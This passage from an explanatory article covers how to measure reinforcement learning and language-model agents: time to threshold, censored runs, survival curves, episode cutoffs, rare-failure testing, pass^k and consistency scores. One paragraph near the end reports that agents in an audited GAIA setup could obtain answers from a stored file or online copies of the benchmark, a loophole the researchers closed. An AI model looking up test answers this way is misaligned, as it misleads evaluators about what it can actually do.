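where $m_k$ is the evaluation result at training step $t_k$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. If evaluations every 10,000 steps give a pole-balancing agent average returns of 310, 420, 480 and 495, its time to the threshold of 475 is 30,000 steps. (Researchers can also start the count when conditions change, which gives a recovery time, discussed under testing in a changed environment.)

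Counting episodes instead of steps can change which agent looks faster. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and has a nearly optimal policy in its second. Another agent finds the goal in 100 steps and improves over many short episodes. The first agent seems to learn much faster when learning is measured in episodes, although both may need about the same number of steps. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend plotting performance against steps.

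### Choosing the level

Suppose one algorithm learns fast and levels off, while another starts slowly and ends higher:

| Training steps | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400 | 150 |
| 200,000 | 600 | 350 |
| 300,000 | 660 | 550 |
| 400,000 | 690 | 750 |
| 500,000 | 710 | 900 |

With a threshold of 500, the fast starter reaches it after 200,000 steps and the slow starter after 300,000. Raising the threshold to 700 reverses the ranking, because the fast starter now needs 500,000 steps and the slow starter 400,000. With a threshold of 800, the fast starter never reaches it.

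Meyer, Ufrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar pair of curves. They conclude that an algorithm's learning time is well defined only for a stated threshold, unless the algorithm provably converges to the best policy. They also propose that one algorithm can be said to beat another only if it is significantly faster for at least one threshold and not significantly slower for any. By that rule, neither algorithm in the table could beat the other, however many runs confirmed the two curves.

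The *area under the learning curve* requires no threshold. Between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, the fast starter's curve averages 626 and the slow starter's 544. Early progress increases the area, so the fast starter ranks first even though the slow starter ends 190 points higher.

Some tasks have an accepted threshold, such as 475 for pole balancing. For others, researchers often derive one from their own results. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 99% of the best performance in any run of any method. In the example, that threshold would be 891, which only the slow starter reaches. One outstanding run can therefore raise the threshold for every method in the comparison.

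A small change in the threshold can also determine which methods have a time to threshold at all. In *Operator World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), only DQN and the paper's own algorithm reached the standard threshold on a simulated taxi task within 1.5 million steps. PPO also reached a marginally lower threshold.

Even estimates of progress across the whole field depend on the score chosen as the threshold. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) tracked how many Atari frames the best algorithms needed to match an older algorithm's median score. The number halved about every 10.8 months for matching DQN, and every 17.8 months for matching C51, a stronger variant of DQN. The C51 estimate ranged from 1.2 to 42.6 months depending on which results were included in the fit.

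### Deciding when an agent has arrived

The formula requires only one crossing, which may be luck. In the earlier example, the policy's expected return stays at exactly 500 throughout training, and evaluation errors have a standard deviation of 50. Each evaluation has a 6.7% chance of exceeding a threshold of 575. The chance of at least one crossing is 75% over twenty evaluations, and a crossing is almost certain over a hundred. Evaluating more often makes the arrival time more precise but also makes a false crossing more likely.

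Patterson and colleagues warn that an agent may cross the threshold by chance long before it has learned a sensible policy. They suggest requiring, say, three results in a row above the threshold. For the unchanging policy, this lowers the chance of meeting the criterion by luck within twenty evaluations from 75% to about 0.5%. They acknowledge that the choice of three has no theoretical basis, and that requiring a much longer streak would start to measure stability as well as speed.

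*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces* (2024) uses a far longer streak, counting the iterations until an agent has solved a maze 25 times in a row. An agent that solves the maze 90% of the time has only a 7% chance of succeeding in all of 25 given attempts, so this count depends heavily on how reliable the agent is.

Patterson and colleagues also suggest calling an agent stable if its performance stays above the threshold after first reaching it. A researcher can measure this by counting how often performance later falls below the threshold.

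The rule for arrival affects the stability count. The ten evaluations in the earlier fluctuation example were 100, 300, 500, 480, 700, 200, 650, 720, 710 and 730. With a threshold of 600 and a single crossing, the agent arrives at the fifth evaluation and dips once, at the sixth. If the rule requires three crossings in a row, to exclude lucky ones, the agent arrives during the seventh to ninth evaluations and never dips. The drop from 700 to 200 then falls in the learning phase, which the stability count doesn't cover. This is a good reason to show the learning curve as well, as Patterson and colleagues recommend.

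Meyer and colleagues include the dips in the time itself. Their estimator counts every step at which too few runs are above the threshold:

$$\hat{S} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{P}_t < \delta\right]$$

Here $\hat{P}_t$ is the share of runs at or above the threshold at step $t$, $\delta$ is the share the researcher requires, and $T$ is the length of training. For the single run above, the estimator counts five evaluations, the four before the first crossing and the one at the later collapse. Meyer and colleagues applied the estimator to agents that choose which antenna should serve a moving phone, with 100 runs per method and an evaluation every 2,000 steps.

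### Runs that never arrive

Suppose three of algorithm A's five runs reach the threshold after 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 million steps, and the other two have not reached it when training stops at 3 million. All five runs of algorithm B reach it after 2.0 million steps.

A's successful runs took 1.23 million steps on average. Counting the two failed runs as if they had reached the threshold at the step limit raises A's mean to 1.94 million. A looks faster than B on both measures, even though two of A's five runs never learned the task.

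Statisticians call A's two failed runs *right-censored* because the researcher knows only that their arrival times exceed 3 million steps. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) points out that treating the end of observation as the time of the event underestimates the true time. Here the underestimate determines the ranking. If training had continued to 3.2 million steps without another arrival, A's mean would be 2.02 million and B would look faster.

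The figure of 1.94 million is still correct as a narrower measure, the average number of steps a run spends before reaching the level, counting only the first 3 million. This is the *restricted mean survival time*, and it makes sense only when the 3-million-step limit is stated with it.

Algorithm A's results are less misleading when the average time to threshold is reported with the share of runs that reached it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) reports both, with the threshold set at 90% of the maximum performance. On a grid world with moving obstacles, the paper's method took an average of 7.0 million steps with a success rate of 45%, and PPO took 7.9 million with 36%. Without the success rates, a reader would not know that both methods usually failed. The difference of 0.9 million steps is also hard to interpret, because the averages leave out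 the failed runs and the successful ones may just have been lucky.

#### Survival curves

A *survival curve* shows the share of runs that have not yet reached the level at each point in training. The usual method of calculating it is the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to logic-solving programs that researchers sometimes stopped early:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

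Each $t_i$ is a time at which at least one run reached the threshold, $d_i$ is the number of runs that reached it then, and $n_i$ is the number still under observation and below the threshold just before $t_i$. For algorithm A, the curve falls to 4/5 at 1.0 million steps, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 at 1.2 million, and to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 at 1.5 million, where it stays up to the limit. B's curve stays at 1 until 2.0 million steps and then falls to 0.

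The curves cross at 2.0 million steps, so the better algorithm depends on how many steps are available. With 1.5 million steps, the estimated chance of success is 60% for A and zero for B, though these estimates come from only five runs. With at least 2 million steps, B is the better choice.

If all unfinished runs stop at the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the share of runs that have not reached the threshold. It becomes useful when runs stop at different times. For example, if a computer fault ended one of A's two unsuccessful runs after 1.1 million steps, counting that run as a failure would put the share reaching the threshold at 60%, and leaving it out would put it at 75%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 73%, because it includes the run until the fault and excludes it afterwards. The method assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the agent's prospects, so stopping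 runs because they look hopeless makes the estimate too optimistic.

#### Restarts and fixed budgets

Another way to combine speed and reliability is to ask how long it would take to get one successful agent by starting again with a new seed after every failure. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) gives the formula for this *expected running time*:

$$\mathrm{ERT} = \frac{r-s}{s}B + \bar{T}$$

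where $r$ is the number of runs, $s$ the number that succeed, $B$ the limit on each run, and $\bar{T}$ the average time of the successes.

| Summary | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the runs that arrived | 1.23 million | 2.0 million |
| Mean with failures counted at the limit | 1.94 million | 2.0 million |
| Share of runs that arrived | 60% | 100% |
| Expected running time with restarts | 3.23 million | 2.0 million |

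Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) simulate such restarts in *COCO*, a system for comparing optimisation programs, by drawing from the recorded runs until they draw a success. They caution that the result can depend heavily on when a program stops an unsuccessful run. If A's trainer stopped every run that hadn't succeeded by 1.5 million steps, the expected running time would fall from 3.23 million to 2.23 million steps. The formula gives no answer if every run fails.

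Meyer and colleagues' estimator can favour either algorithm, depending on the share of runs required to be above the level. Assuming runs stay above the level once they reach it, A needs 1.5 million steps and B needs 2.0 million if the requirement is half of the runs. If the requirement is 80%, A's value is 3 million steps, the full length of training, and B's is still 2.0 million. Meyer and colleagues note that a value equal to the full length of training indicates that some runs never reached the level.

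Researchers can also fix the amount of training and compare the scores at that point. Hansen and colleagues prefer a fixed target, because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, whereas a score twice as good may be easy or hard to achieve. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a fixed number of steps for robotic tasks, because some of its training conditions could not reach an arbitrary threshold. It compares the best failure rate each condition achieved within the number of steps that the fastest condition needed. This gives every condition a value, including those that never reach the threshold.

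### Three meanings of episode duration

In pole balancing, *episode duration* is how long the agent keeps the pole up, and it equals the undiscounted return. Longer episodes are therefore better there, but worse in Mountain Car, where duration is how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

Duration is ambiguous when an episode can end in either success or failure. Suppose a robot has to cross a room full of obstacles. In 60 of 100 episodes it arrives in 40 steps, and in the other 40 episodes it crashes after 10 steps, so its mean duration is 28 steps. A second robot that always arrives in 45 steps has a longer mean duration but is better. Also reporting the share of solved episodes, as Grams does for obstacle avoidance, prevents this confusion.

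Averaging only the successful episodes is no solution by itself. Aumjaud, McAuliffe and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Experiments and Benchmark for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks*, trained a simulated robot arm to move its tip to a target, with ten seeds per algorithm. They defined reach time as the number of steps a successful episode needs to get within a given distance. These are some of their results for a randomly placed target and a distance of 50 mm:

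| Policy | Success ratio | Reach time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with hindsight replay | 0.67 | 11.4 |
| TRPO | 0.05 | 25.7 |
| SAC | 0.02 | 49.7 |
| Random actions | 0.05 | 22.0 |

Random actions had a shorter reach time than seven of the nine trained algorithms. The likely reason is that random movement succeeds mainly when the target happens to be close by. If each failure counts as the full 100 steps of an episode, the random policy averages 96 steps and SAC with hindsight replay 41. (Hindsight replay lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the point it reached as the target.)

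Episode duration would not have helped either, because almost every episode probably lasted the full 100 steps. An episode ended early only if the arm came within 0.5 mm of the target, and even 20 mm was too demanding for most of these policies.

If failed episodes are counted as lasting the full time limit, the mean duration depends on that limit. *OSCAR* (2026), on robots that must decide whether to wait for an obstacle to clear or take another route, counts each failed episode as 3,600 seconds and attributes one competing method's poor average time to this large timeout. With that timeout, a robot that arrives after 200 seconds in 95% of episodes and fails in the rest has a mean of 370 seconds, 180 of which come from the failures.

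Survival curves also work for episodes, but only if researchers distinguish timeouts from crashes, because only a robot that timed out might have arrived later. If the reckless robot's 40 crashes are treated as censored, the Kaplan–Meier formula has 60 episodes left at step 40. The robot arrives in all of them, so the estimated success rate is 100%. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) avoids this error by treating only timeouts as censored and giving unrecoverable failures an infinite time to success. This gives the reckless robot the correct success rate of 60%.

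Arkhangelskiy used this method to compare four policies for a real robot arm that moves objects between bins. The policies had learned from human demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, but the problem of timing them is the same. A policy called ACT came third by average time per object, with times capped at 240 seconds, but first by the probability of beating a human operator's time, because it had more very quick successes. The two policies ahead of it by average time were too close to rank against each other with about 165 episodes each. Arkhangelskiy works for the company behind the benchmark and tested a single robot on four kinds of object, so the ranking matters less than the finding that two reasonable summaries of the same times can put different policies first.

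### Cutoffs

Suppose 90 of 100 episodes take 150 steps and the other 10 would never finish. With a cutoff of 200 steps, the mean duration is

$$\frac{90 \times 150 + 10 \times 200}{100} = 155$$

With a cutoff of 10,000, the mean is 1,135 and the standard deviation rises from 15 to about 2,970, while the median stays at 150. The policy is the same in both cases, but the short cutoff makes an agent that gets stuck in every tenth episode look like a consistent one that is occasionally a little slow.

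Mountain Car shows how much the episode cutoff matters. The original version had no early cutoff, and Patterson and colleagues report that simple agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. A later version introduced a cutoff of 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues trained EQRC, an algorithm that uses a neural network, with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter cutoffs gave much better average performance and much less variation between runs. They conclude that short cutoffs truncate the worst results, so studies that use them understate the variance and overstate average performance.

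A cutoff during training also changes what the agent experiences, because the simulator returns it to the start. Patterson and colleagues compare this to picking up a robot that is stuck in a corner. The reset can spare the agent thousands of useless steps, so part of the improvement may come from an easier task and not only from clipping. Researchers could separate the two effects by training with different cutoffs and evaluating all the resulting policies with the same long cutoff.

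Patterson and colleagues recommend a long episode cutoff that is still shorter than the run, because without one, bad luck can leave even a reasonable agent stuck for the rest of the run. Fixing the total number of training steps, instead of the number of episodes, also keeps experiments to a reasonable length without a short cutoff.

### Before arrival, after arrival and beyond the limit

Time to threshold doesn't show how well an agent performs after reaching the threshold. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) adds a *collapse rate*, the share of later episodes whose return falls below half the threshold (or below twice the threshold, if it is negative). This catches severe failures but not moderate ones. If a pole-balancing agent crosses a threshold of 475 once and then settles at 300, its collapse rate is zero because 300 is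 still above half the threshold, about 238.

Time to threshold also doesn't record what the agent did while learning. Two robots may both need 100,000 steps to learn to carry a cup, even if one breaks five cups and the other breaks five hundred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends including safety in the threshold for tasks where it matters. Its example requires satisfaction with a service to exceed 0.85 while the rate of violations stays below 0.01. But if researchers calculate that rate only from the latest evaluation, an agent that did a lot of damage earlier can still pass, so they also need a running total of violations.

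*ACDC* (2026), on robotic manipulation, reports time to threshold together with *cumulative regret*, which adds up the failure rate over all rounds of training:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1 - s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the success rate in round $t$. If two agents both arrive in round 10, but one had a success rate of 0% in each of the nine earlier rounds and the other 60%, their regret over those rounds is 9 and 3.6. Regret also gives a value to methods that never arrive. On one task in the paper, only the proposed method reached the threshold, after 75 rounds, so the rivals had no times to compare. But regret counts every failure equally, whether the robot missed its target by a centimetre or burnt out a motor.

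Episode duration similarly misses failures that would occur after the cutoff. Suppose a pole-balancing policy keeps the pole upright but lets the cart drift away from the centre by 0.004 units per step. The cart would pass the limit of 2.4 units after 600 steps. With a cutoff of 500 steps, every episode has the maximum duration and return, so the policy looks perfect. A cutoff of 5,000 steps would expose the drift in the first episode.

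## Testing a trained policy over repeated episodes

After training, the trainer can freeze the policy and run it many times under unchanged conditions. Because the policy no longer changes, any variation in its returns comes from the starting state, chance events in the environment, or the policy's own random choices.

Suppose a steady policy gets 900 in every episode. An erratic policy gets 1,000 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other. These are their long-run values on several measures:

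| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 900 | 900 |
| Median | 900 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 300 |
| IQR | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 900 | 500 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 900 | 0 |

The two policies have the same mean, and the one that fails has the higher median. The IQR is 0 for both because the failures make up less than a quarter of the episodes. Chan and colleagues use the CVaR alongside the IQR for fixed policies too, and here only the CVaR reveals the failures. But even the CVaR can miss them if there are too few episodes. A test of ten episodes has a 35% chance of including no failure, and the erratic policy would then look perfectly consistent and 100 points better than the other.

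### Trading average return against spread

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully propose to rank policies by a *lower confidence bound* (LCB), which subtracts a penalty for spread from the average return:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the policy's average return, $\sigma_\pi$ is the spread of its returns, and $\alpha$ is a multiple the user chooses. With the standard deviation as the spread and $\alpha = 1$, the steady policy scores 900 and the erratic one 600. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound equals the average return.

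Flageat, Lim and Cully prefer to measure spread with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their median, because a few extreme episodes barely change it. That is a drawback if the extreme episodes are the failures. Nine in ten of the erratic policy's returns equal its median, so its MAD is 0 and its LCB stays at 900 however large $\alpha$ is. The same problem arises in their motivating example, a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. If the superb breakfasts are all equally good, the MAD is 0 and the burnt eggs lower the LCB only by lowering the mean.

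They tested four algorithms on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with 256 episodes per policy and ten training runs per algorithm. Two were SAC and TD3. The third was an evolution strategy (ES), and the fourth was a variant, R-ES, that also rewards a low standard deviation over 32 trial episodes. Each policy faced the same kind of noise in testing as in training. These are some of the results for Ant, each averaged separately over the middle half of the runs:

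| Noise | Measure | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Mean return | 7,269 | 4,796 | 5,306 | 5,156 |
| Starting state | MAD | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Starting state | LCB, α = 2,000 | 3,646 | 2,394 | 4,627 | 4,865 |
| Actions | Mean return | 6,752 | 5,003 | 4,349 | 4,790 |
| Actions | MAD | 119 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Actions | LCB, α = 2,000 | −231,613 | −211,450 | 2,578 | 3,664 |

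SAC has the highest mean under both kinds of noise, and R-ES has the highest LCB. But an $\alpha$ of 2,000 means giving up 2,000 points of average return to reduce the MAD by one point. With noise only in the starting state, R-ES overtakes SAC at an $\alpha$ of roughly 1,300, and few users would give up that much to remove a spread of 1.7 points from a return of 7,269. With noisy actions, R-ES overtakes SAC at about 17. Giving up 17 points of return per point of MAD is still a lot, because half of SAC's episodes fall within about 119 points of its median, far above R-ES's average. A sensible user would want to know whether SAC occasionally fails badly, which the MAD doesn't measure.

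Flageat, Lim and Cully state that evolution strategies gave more consistent policies under every kind of noise, which is true of Ant but only partly true of HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, plain ES had a larger MAD than TD3 under four of the five kinds, although R-ES had the lowest MAD or came close to it.

#### Who should set the multiple

Flageat, Lim and Cully leave $\alpha$ to the practitioner and point out that all the statistics needed to choose it are available after testing. They used 2,000 for Ant and 200 for HalfCheetah. Choosing $\alpha$ after testing is convenient, but it also lets a researcher pick the value at which a favoured method wins. The person who would suffer from a bad episode, such as the owner of the breakfast robot, should make the choice, preferably before anyone sees the results. A researcher who doesn't know the eventual user can plot the LCB over a range of $\alpha$,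 as the paper also does, so that readers can use the value that suits them.

Skewed returns are a problem for the LCB even when $\alpha$ is well chosen. Suppose a third policy gets 800 in nine episodes out of ten and 1,800 in the other. Its mean is 900 and its standard deviation is 300, so its LCB equals the erratic policy's for every $\alpha$, even though its rare episodes are unusually good and the erratic policy's are disasters. The CVaR for the worst 10% does distinguish them, since it is 800 for the third policy and 0 for the erratic one. When returns fall into clusters like these, reporting how often the policy fails and what return it gets otherwise is simpler still.

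### Ruling out rare failures

If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, the probability that a test of 100 episodes includes no failure is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. Such rare failures also barely lower the average return. If the policy gets a return of 1,000 in a normal episode and 0 in a failed one, its mean return is 999, and even the CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes is 980.

The calculation for failed training runs also applies to episodes. If $n$ independent episodes contain no failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

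$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

One hundred episodes without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs in $n$ episodes, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim requires about 4,700 episodes.

These numbers soon become impractical outside a simulator. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without a fault. They estimate that the company would need to test-drive at least 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million.

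### Searching for failures

Simulated testing can also be too slow. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling over about 300,000 episodes. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on enough random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would therefore have taken longer than the training.

They looked for failures by learning which starting conditions were dangerous. The final agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they used its weaker predecessors:

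1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from this record.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, and run the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

They compared this search with random testing on the humanoid and on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall. The table gives the expected number of episodes to the first failure, as the median of five agents:

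| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search replayed the starting conditions from which the agent had failed during training. It often beat random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed from others.

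#### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search that concentrates on dangerous starts finds far more failures than normal use would produce, so the raw count overstates the risk. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives each failure a weight:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_t)$ is the probability of its starting condition in normal use, and $q(x_t)$ is the probability of that condition in the test. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails from 10% of those and never from the rest, so its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If a tester starts 100 of 200 episodes from hard conditions, about ten will fail. Each failure has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate is $10 \times 0.02/200$, or 1 in 1,000. With 200 ordinary episodes, the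 tester would most likely see no failures.

The weighted method needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000, about 14 and 34 times as many. The reduction is smaller than in the search for a first failure because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

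Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 humanoid policies saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among them. The weighted method selected a policy that was more than three times as robust.

This method depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If the agent fails in a new way from starts with a low predicted risk, the tester will rarely try those starts and will usually underestimate how often the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running random tests in parallel, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. An outside tester may also lack the training records needed to use the method.

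The experiments date from 2018, but the problem remains. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise argue that random testing may rarely encounter the conditions that account for most of the risk. They recommend *accelerated testing*, an engineering practice in which testers run a system through more task cycles, feed it corrupted or adversarial inputs, or impose harsh conditions such as bad weather and faulty tools. Theirs is a perspective paper, so they argue for the approach more than they test it. Failures under added stress are also harder to convert into a failure rate for normal use, because the stressed conditions may not occur in normal use at all, in which case they can't be given a meaningful weight.

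### Repeated success in language-model agents

Language-model agents that book flights or search the web usually receive a success or a failure for each task, and developers report the share of successes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time might have a 90% chance on every task. Or it might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. Repeating each task shows the difference:

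| Agent with a 90% success rate | All eight attempts at a task succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 0.43 | above 0.99 |
| Always the same tasks fail | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Researchers call the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed *pass^k*, and the chance that at least one does *pass@k*. If $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, and $T$ is the number of tasks, then

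$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

If repeated attempts at a task are independent, an agent with an average success rate of 90% must have a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90. The two agents in the table are at these extremes.

A high pass^k is most valuable to someone who repeats the same task. A customer who brings eight different tasks chosen at random has a 0.43 chance of eight successes with either agent. The second agent is still easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

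The 0.43 is $0.9^8$, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Pan and colleagues warn against this calculation for multi-agent systems, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together. They also suggest counting an attempt as a success only if it leaves the right data behind and has no harmful side effects. An airline agent that books the correct flight but cancels another passenger's would then fail.

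#### Consistency scores for fifteen agents

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for every model that allowed it.

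Their measure of *outcome consistency* gives each task a score of

$$c = (2s - 1)^2$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts at that task that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task counts as 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the attempts split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. With five attempts the scale doesn't reach 0. An agent whose every result is a coin flip would score 0.20 on average, since some tasks come out unanimous by luck. Scores from studies with different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

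The first version of the study used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The formula gave 0 to every task unless its attempts all succeeded or all failed, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. *New Paper*, an early summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports a range of 30% to 75%, which the correction has superseded. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

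Accuracy has improved much faster than consistency. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy rose from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829. The benchmark has only 26 tasks, so a single task changing from a three-to-two split to unanimity would raise consistency by more than that. On GAIA, which has more tasks and gives firmer evidence, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 62.8% and outcome consistency only from 0.58 to 0.60, judging by the two models' overall averages.

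An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page of GAIA results lists the same outcome consistency, 0.84, for the least accurate agent, which succeeds 12.9% of the time, and the most accurate, which succeeds 79.2% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail the hard tasks every time. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure, so it is the better measure for someone who needs the task done.

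#### Same result, different route

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions an agent took in its five attempts. One measure compares only how often each type of action occurs, and another also accounts for the order. If an agent searches, reads and answers in one attempt, and reads, searches and answers in the next, the first measure gives 1 and the second about 0.33.

All 15 agents scored higher on the first measure than on the second. On τ-bench, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.82. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary their order. Part of the gap probably comes from how the measures are defined, since a change of order lowers only the second. Varying the order isn't necessarily a fault, although it makes an agent harder to audit.

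The resources an attempt uses can vary even if the result doesn't. *Resource consistency* is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of time, money or other resources divided by their mean, averaged over the types of resource. On GAIA the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.77, which correspond to a typical variation of about 62% and 26% of the mean, respectively. If a company budgeted for the average cost of a task, the actual cost would often be far from that amount.

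Unpredictable failures matter less if the agent can flag when it has probably failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. When one successful τ-bench run was compared with one failed run, GPT-5.5 had reported more confidence in the success 72% of the time. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The study used one software setup per benchmark, and the researchers caution that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in practice. The study also can't show whether any agent is ready to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating that accuracy would take 3,000 to 300,000 attempts without a failure. Each agent made only 825 attempts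 on GAIA, and five attempts at the same task provide less evidence than one attempt at each of five different tasks.

### Conditions missing from the test

Running more episodes makes an estimate more precise only for the conditions tested. If a simulator has no randomness, always starts in the same state, and runs a policy that makes no random choices, then 3,000 episodes will all be identical. The spread is zero, and the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply because the episodes are not independent.

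Random starting states help test a policy, but only within the range they cover. Every pole-balancing episode begins with the pole nearly upright. A policy that keeps it there could pass a million episodes without ever being tested on recovering from a lean of 8 degrees. The guided search of Uesato and colleagues has the same limit, because it draws its starting conditions from the distribution used in ordinary testing. Their driving test varied the shape of the track, so even a complete search would have left icy roads untested.

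A flaw in the test environment can also produce the same misleading success every time. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA setup, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a stored file or from online copies of the benchmark. They blocked access to both before publishing the final results. An agent that looks up the answer in all five attempts gets full marks for accuracy and consistency, even if it cannot do the task.

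Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence from within that range. The evidence also applies only to the exact version of the system that was tested. If the developer retrains the policy or changes its tools, testers have to repeat the affected tests, and 3,000 episodes without a failure on the old version do not count towards the new one. For conditions outside the stated range, testers have to create the disturbances themselves or search for the worst one the policy might face.

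## Testing a trained policy under perturbation

To measure robustness, a tester applies perturbations to a trained policy and records how far its return falls below the return without them. In pole balancing, the tester might add an error to the angle reading or weaken the pushes. The policy stays frozen, as in a repeated test, but the tester changes one condition at a time.

### Running the test

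The tester begins by choosing what to disturb. There are five main targets:

- *Observation*: what the policy perceives, for example an angle reading that is wrong by two degrees
- *Action*: what happens when the policy acts, for example a motor that sometimes pushes the wrong way
- *Dynamics*: how the environment responds, for example a gust of wind or a heavier pole
- *Reward signal*: the reward that the agent receives
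- *Parameters*: the numbers inside the policy's own network

Disturbing the reward signal matters mainly during training. A frozen policy no longer learns, so false rewards don't affect it unless it takes the reward as an input. The tester should always compute the return from the true rewards, because otherwise the score could change without any change in behaviour.

A useful range of disturbance sizes starts at zero, covers the sizes the policy is likely to meet, and continues until the policy fails. Measurements from the real system help to set this range. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, trained policies that decide each month whether a simulated patient with prostate cancer should take a drug. The policies rely on PSA, a blood marker that tracks tumour size. The tests included random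 errors of up to about 20% in PSA, because two real measurements have to differ by about 19% before a doctor can tell the change from ordinary variation.

The tester then runs *matched* episodes, which use the same starting states and the same chance events at every perturbation size. Suppose a pole-balancing policy gets returns of 480, 300, 500 and 420 from four starting states, and 460, 285, 478 and 401 from the same four states with a sensor error. The drops are 20, 15, 22 and 19, so the mean drop is 19 with a standard error of about 1.5. If the same eight returns had come from eight unrelated starting states, the standard error of the difference would be about 63, and a drop of 19 would be too small to detect.

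### Summarising a perturbation curve

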